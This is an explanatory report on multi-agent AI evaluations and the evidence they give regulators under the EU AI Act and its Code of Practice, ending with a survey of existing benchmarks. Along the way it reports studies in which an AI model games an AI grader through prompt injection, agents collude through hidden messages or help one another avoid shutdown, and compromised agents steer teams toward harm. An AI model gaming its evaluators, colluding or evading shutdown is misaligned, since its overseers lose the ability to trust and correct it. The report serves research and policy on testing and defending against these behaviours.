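# Multi-agent evaluations and benchmarks as evidence for AI regulation

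## What multi-agent evaluation is and why single-model tests miss some risks

A multi-agent evaluation is a structured test of how two or more AI agents behave when they can affect one another. In most tests of AI systems, a tester gives a single model a question or task and scores the result. A multi-agent evaluation puts several agents into the same conversation, simulated workplace or market and scores what the group does. Such tests matter to regulators because some harms appear only when several systems interact. For example, pricing programs at rival petrol stations can settle on high prices even though none of the programs is faulty.

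### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model together with software that lets it observe an environment and take actions in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes this as a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with whatever tools are available, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Two copies of one model running this way count as two agents because each has its own context (the text and records it works from).

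A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, apart from coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. But agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of customer-service systems. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, also defines these systems by interaction. It counts a pipeline that drafts, criticises and checks its own work as one participant, however many models the pipeline calls.

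An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that testers can compare results.

"Can do" and "tends to do" come apart. A capability is what a model is able to do; a propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. An experiment by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the difference plain. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned prompt injection, the trick of hijacking a language model with text that poses as an instruction. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. Told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried the trick in 4% of cases, and got the scorer to return 1000 on a scale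 that stopped at 10. Told that people would do the scoring, it never tried. Nobody had asked for an attack, so the 4% measures propensity, and the propensity depended on who was at the other end. (The model was small and specially prepared, so the figure itself tells us little about current systems.)

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

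Miscoordination is harm that arises when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate effectively. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe only if everyone chooses the same side. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American rules require, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the specialised training.

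Conflict is harm that arises when agents with different goals act against each other or against third parties. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can pick one later and cancel the rest. This helps the user but keeps other diners from booking and leaves the restaurants with cancellations. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly different goals where some alternative would have left one party better off and nobody worse off. Their definition includes an overfished lake as well as a war.

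Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or breaks the rules they were meant to follow. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose where stations had few competitors, and motorists paid more. Drawing on research by Assad and co-authors, Hammond and colleagues give the rise as 28% in markets with two sellers, while Reid and colleagues give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate, but adjusted to what they observed.

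Matching the other agent's behaviour is thus a success when two drivers share a road and a failure when two petrol stations set prices. Testers have to decide what a good outcome would be, and for whom, before they can score anything. The three failures may also develop differently over time. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals conflict with the outcome people want and greater ability may make things worse. Better scores on teamwork would therefore be poor evidence about price-fixing.

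Some failures come from plain incompetence or from security holes, and the agents' goals have little to do with them. The report deals with these under seven risk factors, conditions that make failures of any kind more likely. The factors overlap, and the list does not claim to be complete:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, like the seller of a used car, and may gain by hiding it.
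- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in the topology (the pattern of who can communicate with whom), can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and later the choices of developers and customers, can favour agents that deceive or exploit others.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adjusting to one another can fall into feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 Flash Crash.
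- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would benefit everyone, while agents that can make them can also make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can show abilities, or behave as if it had goals, that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: many agents together can mount attacks that one could not, and the connections between agents give attackers new ways in.

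Emergent agency was the most speculative of these in early 2025, when Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents. Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues cited experiments in which populations of language models developed shared conventions and shared biases without central direction. These experiments fall far short of showing a group with dangerous aims, but they provide some evidence of emergent group behavior.

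### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Alignment, in the narrow sense, means that an AI system acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. Two systems that are each aligned in this sense can still conflict. The restaurant assistant is perfectly aligned with its user, but a town full of such assistants would make reservations useless. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case within a single company, where a team of agents shares a fixed daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever a call would advance its own task, so the allowance runs out well before the daily reset and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little. An auditor who read each agent's log separately would find nothing to object to.

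Errors can also build up as one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This test needed only one model, but evaluators would have to think of running it in a loop to find the problem.

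Testing models separately can also miss risks that arise when their abilities are combined. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that a pair of models produced unsafe output far more often than either model did alone.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines an emergent systemic risk as a property of a group that single-model evaluations cannot observe, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The definition is useful for deciding what to look for. However, single-model tests miss these risks by definition, and the paper has no experiments of its own to show how many real failures fit the description.

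Yang and colleagues rightly caution that a failure observed in a group of agents may have nothing to do with the group. A model that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page when working alone will probably obey them in a team as well. They propose cutting the connection between the agents and running the test again. If the failure stays much the same, it came from the individual agents; if it becomes rarer or less damaging, interaction was amplifying it; and if it disappears, interaction produced it. Collusion needs a different comparison, because agents can't collude without some relation to each other, and cutting the connection removes that relation. The tester must instead keep the relation in place and vary something else. Yang and colleagues add that interaction does not always make a system less secure, since the same design can raise risk with one set of models and roles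 and lower it with another.

Without such a check, researchers classify the same behaviour differently. Bisconti and colleagues list sycophancy (agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy) and covert scheming among the risks of interaction between language models. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) lists both as risks of a single agent with its tools and surroundings. The second classification seems the better default, since a tester can look for sycophancy with one model and one user. Researchers who call it a multi-agent risk should show that contact with other agents makes it worse.

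### What a tester can see and control

How far a tester can apply this depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance their agents share.

The easiest multi-agent system to test is one company's own team of agents. The company chooses the models, sets their permissions and keeps the logs. It can run the whole system in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the working environment), switch off one agent, corrupt a message on purpose, and repeat the run as often as its budget allows. An outside tester could do the same with the company's cooperation. Testing is still difficult, because the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across several agents' records, the number of possible system states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point does not always lead to the same result.

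When agents from different companies interact under shared rules, a company can inspect its own purchasing agent but cannot inspect the supplier's selling agent or copy it into a sandbox. Even a field labelled "deadline" may mean different things to the two companies. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment. Without them, a company can build stand-ins for the other side's agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real agents work. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy may keep developers from testing together, and suggest that governments could help bring them together. Where a marketplace sets the rules, its operator can watch for prices that move in step across all sellers, which no individual seller can do. Sellers also may not want to look, because collusion, unlike most of these failures, tends to profit the companies whose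 agents take part.

In a market or network with no one in charge, a tester controls little beyond their own agent. They may not know who runs the other agents, which models those agents use, or how many independent parties there are. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. A tester can still attack their own agent in the role of a hostile stranger, or simulate the population. Hammond and colleagues point out that a large simulation using the most advanced agents would cost too much to run, while a cheaper one using smaller models is informative only to the extent that those models behave like the larger ones. Monitoring the real population would avoid this problem, but Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for doing so in open environments does not yet exist.

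### When a single-model test is enough

Group tests are expensive and hard to interpret, and they aren't always needed. The clearest case is a failure that the group inherits from an individual agent. If an agent leaks confidential data to anyone who asks politely, a tester will find the problem by politely asking that agent alone.

A single-model test can also settle a question about a group when the group failure requires a skill that a tester can check in isolation. For example, agents that collude through messages hidden in ordinary text must be able to write and read such messages. A model that cannot do this cannot collude that way, though later models might. But the result of Jones and colleagues means that one system may supply what another lacks, so a missing skill is reassuring only if every agent involved would need it. Finding the skill in a model shows a capability, but does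 not show whether the model would use it against the people it works for. That propensity may change with the other agents it interacts with, as it did for the film reviews.

Single-model tests are inadequate when the harm depends on feedback over many steps. A tester can ask a pricing agent what it would charge today and get a sensible answer, but can't tell from that answer where prices will stand after several hundred rounds of sellers' agents responding to one another. Reid and colleagues observe that failures of this kind need time to emerge and spread, and that question-and-answer tests generally cannot identify them.

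Single-model tests also miss outcomes that exist only at the level of the group, such as a market price, an exhausted allowance or a blocked road. The two driving models would presumably both have passed if each had been graded separately against the rule it had learned, because the ambulance gets stuck only when both models are on the same street.

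## What regulators have to decide and what evidence the rules require

A test of interacting agents is useful to a regulator only if its result could change a decision. AI rules mostly lead to four decisions: whether a company may release a model, which rules apply to a system, what conditions attach to its use, and when the authorities should intervene. The European Union's AI Act deals with all four. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls it the most comprehensive AI framework now in application. (Nugteren is a policy fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft.)

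The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can serve many purposes. An AI system is the product people use, such as software for sorting CVs. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a model or system and places it on the market. Some fall on the deployer, the party that uses it under its own authority. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. Among legal models and systems, the strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, and "high-risk" systems. An agent can fall under both the model rules and the system rules, and it can involve three companies, one that trains the model, one that adds the tools and instructions, and one that uses the agent.

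### The four decisions

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model decides whether to release it, and no authority has to license it first. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of a voluntary code on how to make that decision. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the procedure for models with systemic risk. The provider defines measurable tiers of risk in advance, tests which tier the model has reached, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Suppose one tier begins where a model can break into a well-defended company network, and a single copy of the model fails but fifty copies that divide the work succeed. A provider that tested only a single copy would put the model in the wrong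 tier.

Classification depends much more on a system's purpose than on its behavior, so measurements are less useful here. They could show whether one agent in a chain influences the final decision about a person, which matters under guidelines that the European Commission is drafting. Evidence of serious harm could also persuade the Commission to add a new use to the high-risk list, as the Act allows.

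Measurements could be more useful for setting the conditions of use. A test might show that a team of five agents keeps to its permissions while a team of fifty doesn't, or that errors spread only if every agent can edit a shared file. The provider could then limit team size or shared access in its instructions, which deployers of high-risk systems have to follow. For models, Samwald and colleagues suggest opening access in stages, starting with vetted users.

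After harm occurs, a regulator needs to know whose product to restrict. If the harm occurs only when two particular companies' agents interact, restricting either agent would stop it, and the regulator can choose the cheaper fix. If one company's agent causes the harm with any partner, restricting its partners won't stop it. A tester can tell these cases apart by swapping agents, provided both companies cooperate.

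### What the Code of Practice covers

Every provider that follows the Code treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each provider also compiles its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then examines the nature and possible sources of these risks and decides which are systemic.

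The sources include interaction between agents. Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code, on model propensities, lists "colluding" with other AI models or systems (point 9) and mis-coordination or conflict with them (point 10). Appendix 1.3.3, on a model's surroundings and what they allow it to do, lists interactions with other AI models or systems (point 12). Samwald and colleagues describe all the entries as "potential" sources, for use in identifying risks. A provider should therefore consider collusion when it asks, for example, what its model might do to public safety. It need not run a collusion test or define a tier for collusion unless this leads it to identify a systemic risk. But it must describe how it identified risks in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so officials can ask why collusion is missing if the report leaves it out.

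Under the Code, a provider's duty to evaluate a risk begins once the provider has identified it. The Code also lists techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as ways to identify models and specialised communication protocols, as one of eight examples of measures that a provider might take. Nugteren overstates both provisions, describing collusion and miscoordination as propensities "requiring evaluation" and the techniques for safe ecosystems as a requirement.

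Many harms from interacting agents would also fall outside the legal definition of a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The pricing programs at German petrol stations were not language models, so a provider could reasonably argue that such price-fixing is not specific to advanced AI. Collusion through hidden messages that only the strongest models can write would fit the definition better.

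A provider could still have to run a multi-agent test for two reasons. The first is the four risks on every list. Agents that help one another avoid shutdown would be a loss-of-control problem, and Samwald and colleagues expressly include the scaling-up of attacks under cyber offence. The second is the rules on how to test. A provider has to match the conditions in which it expects people to use the model, including comparable tools and supporting software, and has to look at how customers already use similar models. A company that markets its model for teams of coding agents would struggle to defend a test of one copy working alone. These rules are probably the firmest basis in the Code for multi-agent testing, even though they never mention groups of agents.

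The Code, however, removes some duties if a provider can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, including the duty to give outside evaluators access after release. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks relevant to the risk, and must have no known differences that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater. But two models with equal scores on single-model benchmarks may behave very differently in a group, and a provider that has never tested them in groups will not know of that difference.

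### What the Act requires before and after release

The Code is only one way to comply with the Act, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Act itself sets the duties, and three of its articles matter most for interacting agents. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates for high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates for models.

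| Article | Who has to comply | From when | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources |
| 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks; test the system before release |
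| 72(2) | Providers of high-risk systems | As for Article 9 | Monitor the system in use, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems |

Nugteren argues that these duties assume each provider can assess risks within its own scope of control, and that interacting agents break this assumption. Each provider sees only its own side of an interaction, and tests of a model's propensities cannot detect dynamics that arise only when models interact. No provider can test its agent against every possible partner. But companies are adopting shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent, which let agents from different providers work together, so providers will find it harder to claim that these interactions are unforeseeable. This leaves providers of high-risk systems unsure what Article 9 requires of them.

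The Act's wording partly supports this. Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse to include use that may result from interaction with other AI systems, so a provider can't assess its system in isolation. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. This limit is very close to the assumption Nugteren describes.

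When an agent screens job applications, applicants' own agents may learn which phrases it rewards and fill every letter with them. The screener's provider can foresee this, test it with stand-in applicants and change the design, so Article 9 seems to apply. But if twenty employers each use a fairly accurate screener from a different provider, and all twenty reject the same people, any one provider could argue that it cannot fix the pattern by redesigning its own product. Article 9(3) gives that argument some support.

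Nugteren's point about propensity tests is too strong, however. A tester can give a model a partner, as Hammond and colleagues did in their film-review experiment. A provider can run copies of its own model together and add any publicly available rival model. But it can't obtain the partners its agent will actually meet, and a better test of its own model would not solve that problem.

Article 55 goes further than Article 9 in covering systemic risks that stem from anyone's use of a model. But each provider assesses its own model, and nobody has to assess a pair of models together. The experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much this could miss. By Nugteren's account, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% for either model alone. Jones and colleagues were concerned with an adversary who uses both models, so it is a little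 misleading of Nugteren to attribute the failure solely to interaction. The experiment is good evidence that separate assessments can miss a danger, but weaker evidence that agents left to themselves will produce it.

The criticism is most convincing for Article 72(2), the only one of the three articles that mentions interaction with other AI systems. A provider must collect data on how its system performs, from deployers or other sources, but the article gives it no right to another provider's logs. The provider could record every message its agent sent and received and still not know why the other agent answered as it did. The words "where relevant" could also allow a provider to decide that there is nothing to analyse.

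### When linked agents count as one system

Articles 9 and 72 apply only to high-risk systems, so whether they cover a group of agents depends on how officials classify it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The provider's description of the product largely determines its intended purpose.

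The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) count several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, one agent might collect job applications, another summarise them and a third rank the candidates. Under the draft, a company that sells the three as a set for recruitment has a single high-risk system, and it cannot exempt the summariser as a minor task. Having a person approve the ranking does not exempt the system either, since human involvement does not change its purpose. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the similar example of agents that supply data to a decision-making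 system.

The European Commission would still exempt a purely procedural or preparatory function if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing that materially influences an individual case. In a multi-agent test, a tester could replace one agent's output with neutral text and count how many final decisions change. If almost none do, the provider has a better case for treating the agent as separate.

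Under the draft, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for all sorts of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The draft also covers companies that change an agent's purpose. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants may legally become a provider, with a provider's duties, because it has made such a change.

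The rule on linked agents makes it much easier for authorities to require multi-agent testing. A provider that has to treat three agents as one system should test the three together, and an authority can object to a file with three separate reports. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### Agents under separate control

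The draft helps when someone has combined the agents for a purpose. As Nugteren points out, it doesn't cover collective risks among separately controlled agents, where no single configuration serves a high-risk purpose. Many such agents fall outside the high-risk rules, so no provider has to assess what they do as a group.

When competing online shops each run a pricing agent, for example, none of them has a high-risk system, because Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not the pricing of shoes or petrol. The agents don't form a combined system either, because the competing shops have no common purpose. If prices drift upwards together, nobody has breached Article 9 or Article 72(2). Article 55 applies only if the agents run on one of the most advanced models, and even then the model's provider may know little about the market.

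Putting pricing agents on the high-risk list might not close the gap, because Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and overpaying for shoes is an economic loss. A provider could test its agent thoroughly for discrimination against customers without testing what happens to prices when competitors use similar agents. Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider making sufficiently autonomous agents high-risk whatever their purpose. That would bring more providers under the Act but would not by itself let any of them see the whole market.

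The gap is narrower in areas that the Act already covers. An employer's screening agent is high-risk no matter who or what wrote the applications it reads, and its provider has to consider foreseeable interactions with applicants' agents. The providers of those agents may have no such duties, so the screening agent's provider could have to test both sides of the exchange on its own.

### Competition and financial authorities

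Nugteren accepts that some of these risks belong under other areas of law, such as cartel-like collusion under competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices between companies that restrict competition. It applies whether people or software set the prices, and the Commission doesn't have to classify the software first.

The ban applies only if there is some kind of contact or understanding between companies. A company is allowed to watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them on its own, even if customers end up paying more. An authority could get useful evidence from a multi-agent test that runs the same pricing agents with and without a way to exchange messages. If prices rise only when the agents can communicate, the result points towards a concerted practice, but if they rise either way, customers may be worse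 off without anyone having broken the law. The Commission can also open an inquiry into a whole sector when prices look suspiciously rigid, before it has a case against any particular company. Competition law is better suited to group behaviour than the AI Act in this respect, because the inquiry can start from the market. But competition law does not oblige companies to test a pricing agent before they use it.

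Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, exchanges must require their members to test trading algorithms and must provide environments for this, so that the algorithms don't create disorderly trading. An exchange must also be able to slow the flow of orders. These rules are the nearest existing model for testing agents that belong to different companies. The model depends on a central operator that can set conditions for everyone, such as the operator of a large online marketplace, and the open internet has no such operator.

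Financial supervisors will also have to deal with the AI Act, because its high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, already describes the new dates and the draft guidance on its supervision pages.

### Singapore and the United States

In 2026 Singapore published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. According to Nugteren, it includes a warning that system-level risks can arise when agents interact, and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Its description of the problem is more direct than the AI Act's, but no authority can use it to withdraw a product.

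The US framework is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for arrangements to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. American officials have influenced releases more directly than the Commission has so far. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the government would not disclose details, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials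 examine groups of agents. A company that wanted to submit multi-agent results would have no public standard to meet.

The EU therefore has the most explicit legal duty to analyse interactions, Singapore has given the most direct warning about them, and the United States has made the most forceful recent use of power over releases. None of the three has a public, binding test for groups of agents.

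### The position in December 2026

The duty under Article 72(2) to analyse interactions will not apply for another year. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research reports that one of these standards, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the others were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. This matters because a provider that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, and following the Code of Practice cannot create that presumption.

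The guidelines on high-risk systems are also unfinished. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version, which the Commission had not adopted by early December. Until it does, the rule that linked agents count as one system is a proposal.

The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, are now enforceable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after a series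 of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that it could withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that a company is still testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and its central concepts are about placing products on the market. The dispute matters for multi-agent testing because agents in a test can reach real systems before there is a product to recall, as several did in 2026.

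By late November the Commission was still gathering information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. None of the questions Uuk describes is about how the agents behaved towards one another. Three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also called on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside advisers, met on 16 November and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its future work.

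## What existing benchmarks cover and what they leave out

Before a regulator asks for a new test of interacting agents, it should check whether a suitable one already exists. Researchers have built dozens of multi-agent tests in the past few years. Most cover either ordinary teamwork or attacks on a team, and few cover the dangers that the EU's Code of Practice lists for every provider.

### How to check for a usable test

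The search needs a narrow question. For the three-agent recruitment product in the previous section, for example, a tester might ask whether health information in an application reaches the agent that ranks the candidates, which should never receive it.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, AgentLeak, that comes close. It has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and it checks the messages between agents, their shared memory and what they send to their tools. An audit of the final output alone would have missed 41.7% of the leaks and other violations. The tester would still need to check whether the corporate scenarios resemble recruitment and whether the agents pass work along a similar chain. A loose match is risky, because Li and colleagues also found that different safety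 benchmarks rank the same models in very different orders.

The tester also has to be able to run the benchmark. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found code, data or other materials for 31 of them. Of the 44, 32 give information about the models, and only 18 give the exact number of agents, which a tester needs to repeat the evaluation properly.

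Finally, the result has to provide evidence about interaction. For 21 of the 44 works, Yang and colleagues thought a comparison with a single agent would show whether the group made things worse. Only six of those 21 made the comparison. The other 15 show only that an attack succeeds against a group.

If no existing benchmark fits, adapting one may take less work than building a new one. ACIArena, for example, has documented ways to add new agent systems, attacks and defences. Moving a component from one benchmark to another usually takes extra work, though, because their formats for tasks and records differ.

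### The benchmarks that companies report

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code of Practice. They found none on collusion with other AI systems and none on mis-coordination or conflict.

They started from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and noted which benchmarks these companies used. They then kept benchmarks whose questions might reveal something on the Code's list, and left out pure tests of coding and mathematics. This gave them five sets:

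- MMLU, with exam questions in 57 subjects
- BBQ, on social bias
- Big Bench Hard, on difficult reasoning
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge
- TruthfulQA, on popular misconceptions

The researchers added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions, to see whether recent benchmarks did better. MMLU and BBQ make up almost 90% of the total.

Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions. To choose one, they compared three models' labels with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. They picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

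The sorting was also lenient. More than 88,000 MMLU questions counted as tests of hallucination (making things up), only because a model that gets a fact wrong has said something false. Prandi and colleagues argue that such a method would not produce a count of zero by accident.

They are probably right, but the zero is less surprising than it sounds. In all six sets, one model answers one question at a time with no other agent present, so the sets could hardly test interaction. The same sorting found no questions on evading human oversight or on self-replication, which also depend on what a model does and not just on what it answers. The expert labels don't settle whether the zero is correct, because if the sample contained no questions about collusion, the agreement scores cannot show whether Gemini would have recognised one.

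A set of questions could at most test a skill that collusion requires, not collusion itself. For example, Subversion Strategy Eval tests skills that a model would need to sabotage a large AI research project, but the model never interacts with another agent.

The study therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a provider's scores on these six benchmarks are not evidence about collusion. It does not show that nobody has built a suitable test, or that companies run none in private. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have confidential evaluations done by organisations such as METR and Apollo. Like Nugteren, they slightly overstate what the Code requires by describing its list as things that providers must evaluate.

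### Teamwork and party games

Searching specifically for multi-agent tests gives different results. For a college class, a student searched Google Scholar for papers on multi-agent evaluations or benchmarks of language models and saved the first 500 results. The student used OpenAI's o1 model to narrow these to 85, then read the abstracts, and sometimes the papers, and kept 29. References in other papers led to two more, and colleagues suggested one, for a total of 32.

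Of these, 26 measure miscoordination, about half measure conflict and only five measure collusion. Some papers count in more than one category. In GovSim, one of the conflict tests, agents share a limited resource and can negotiate how much each may take before it runs out. Most of the other conflict tests are also economic games or party games.

All five collusion papers use party games. Two use Avalon, one uses Werewolf and two use word-guessing games such as Chameleon. In Avalon, players belong to secret teams and try to work out who is on the other side. A model that plays well can keep a secret and get others to reveal theirs, and a colluding agent would need both skills. But the rules encourage players to deceive one another, so a high score is evidence of capability and only weak evidence of whether the model would deceive an employer who expected honesty.

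Few of the 32 papers address the dangers named in AI developers' safety policies. Three deal with persuasion, one with autonomy and one with AI research. None deals with cyber-attacks or with chemical or biological weapons. The count for persuasion is generous because it includes lying in a board game, while the policies cover dangers such as political influence across a whole country.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. One person did all the sorting, mostly from abstracts, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The check on o1's screening covered only 30 papers. The search would also miss work that its authors didn't describe as a multi-agent evaluation. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, a 2024 conference paper about hidden messages, is not among the five, either because the search missed it or it didn't fit the student's definition. Quite a few such mistakes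 could occur without closing the gap between 26 and 5. But the newest works the student cites are from 2025, and researchers have since built collusion tests that are not party games.

### Nine safety benchmarks for groups

Li and colleagues searched for safety benchmarks between January and March 2026 and published their catalogue in May. They found 40 that let a language model act, through tools or in some environment, and that explicitly measure safety. Nine of these are mainly about multi-agent risk, more than in any of the other nine risk categories.

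Three of the nine benchmarks test collusion, in settings such as price-setting, fraud on social platforms and the sharing of hospital resources. Another four mostly test attacks on a team of agents. PsySafe gives one or more agents a malign personality and tests whether the others follow. BAD-ACTS places a compromised agent inside a team, where it tries to get the others to do something harmful. The agent succeeded in 3% to 53% of attempts, depending on the model and how the agents worked together. TAMAS contains 300 attacks, including some in which one agent impersonates another.

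SafeAgents compares ways of organising a team of agents. On RedCode, an existing safety test, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central coordinator. Yang and colleagues found that most of the work they audited lacked this kind of comparison.

The last two, AgentLeak and MAGPIE, are about privacy. In MAGPIE, agents have to share enough information to finish a joint task while keeping other information private, with no attacker involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information even when explicitly instructed not to.

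Li and colleagues call this group "broad in topics but narrow in methodology". All nine benchmarks run in a sandbox and give the agents a limited, fixed set of tools. A team that does no harm under these conditions may be safe, or it may lack the means to do harm. Six of the nine measure only safety, so a team that refused every task could get an excellent score. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark for cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake causes further mistakes elsewhere.

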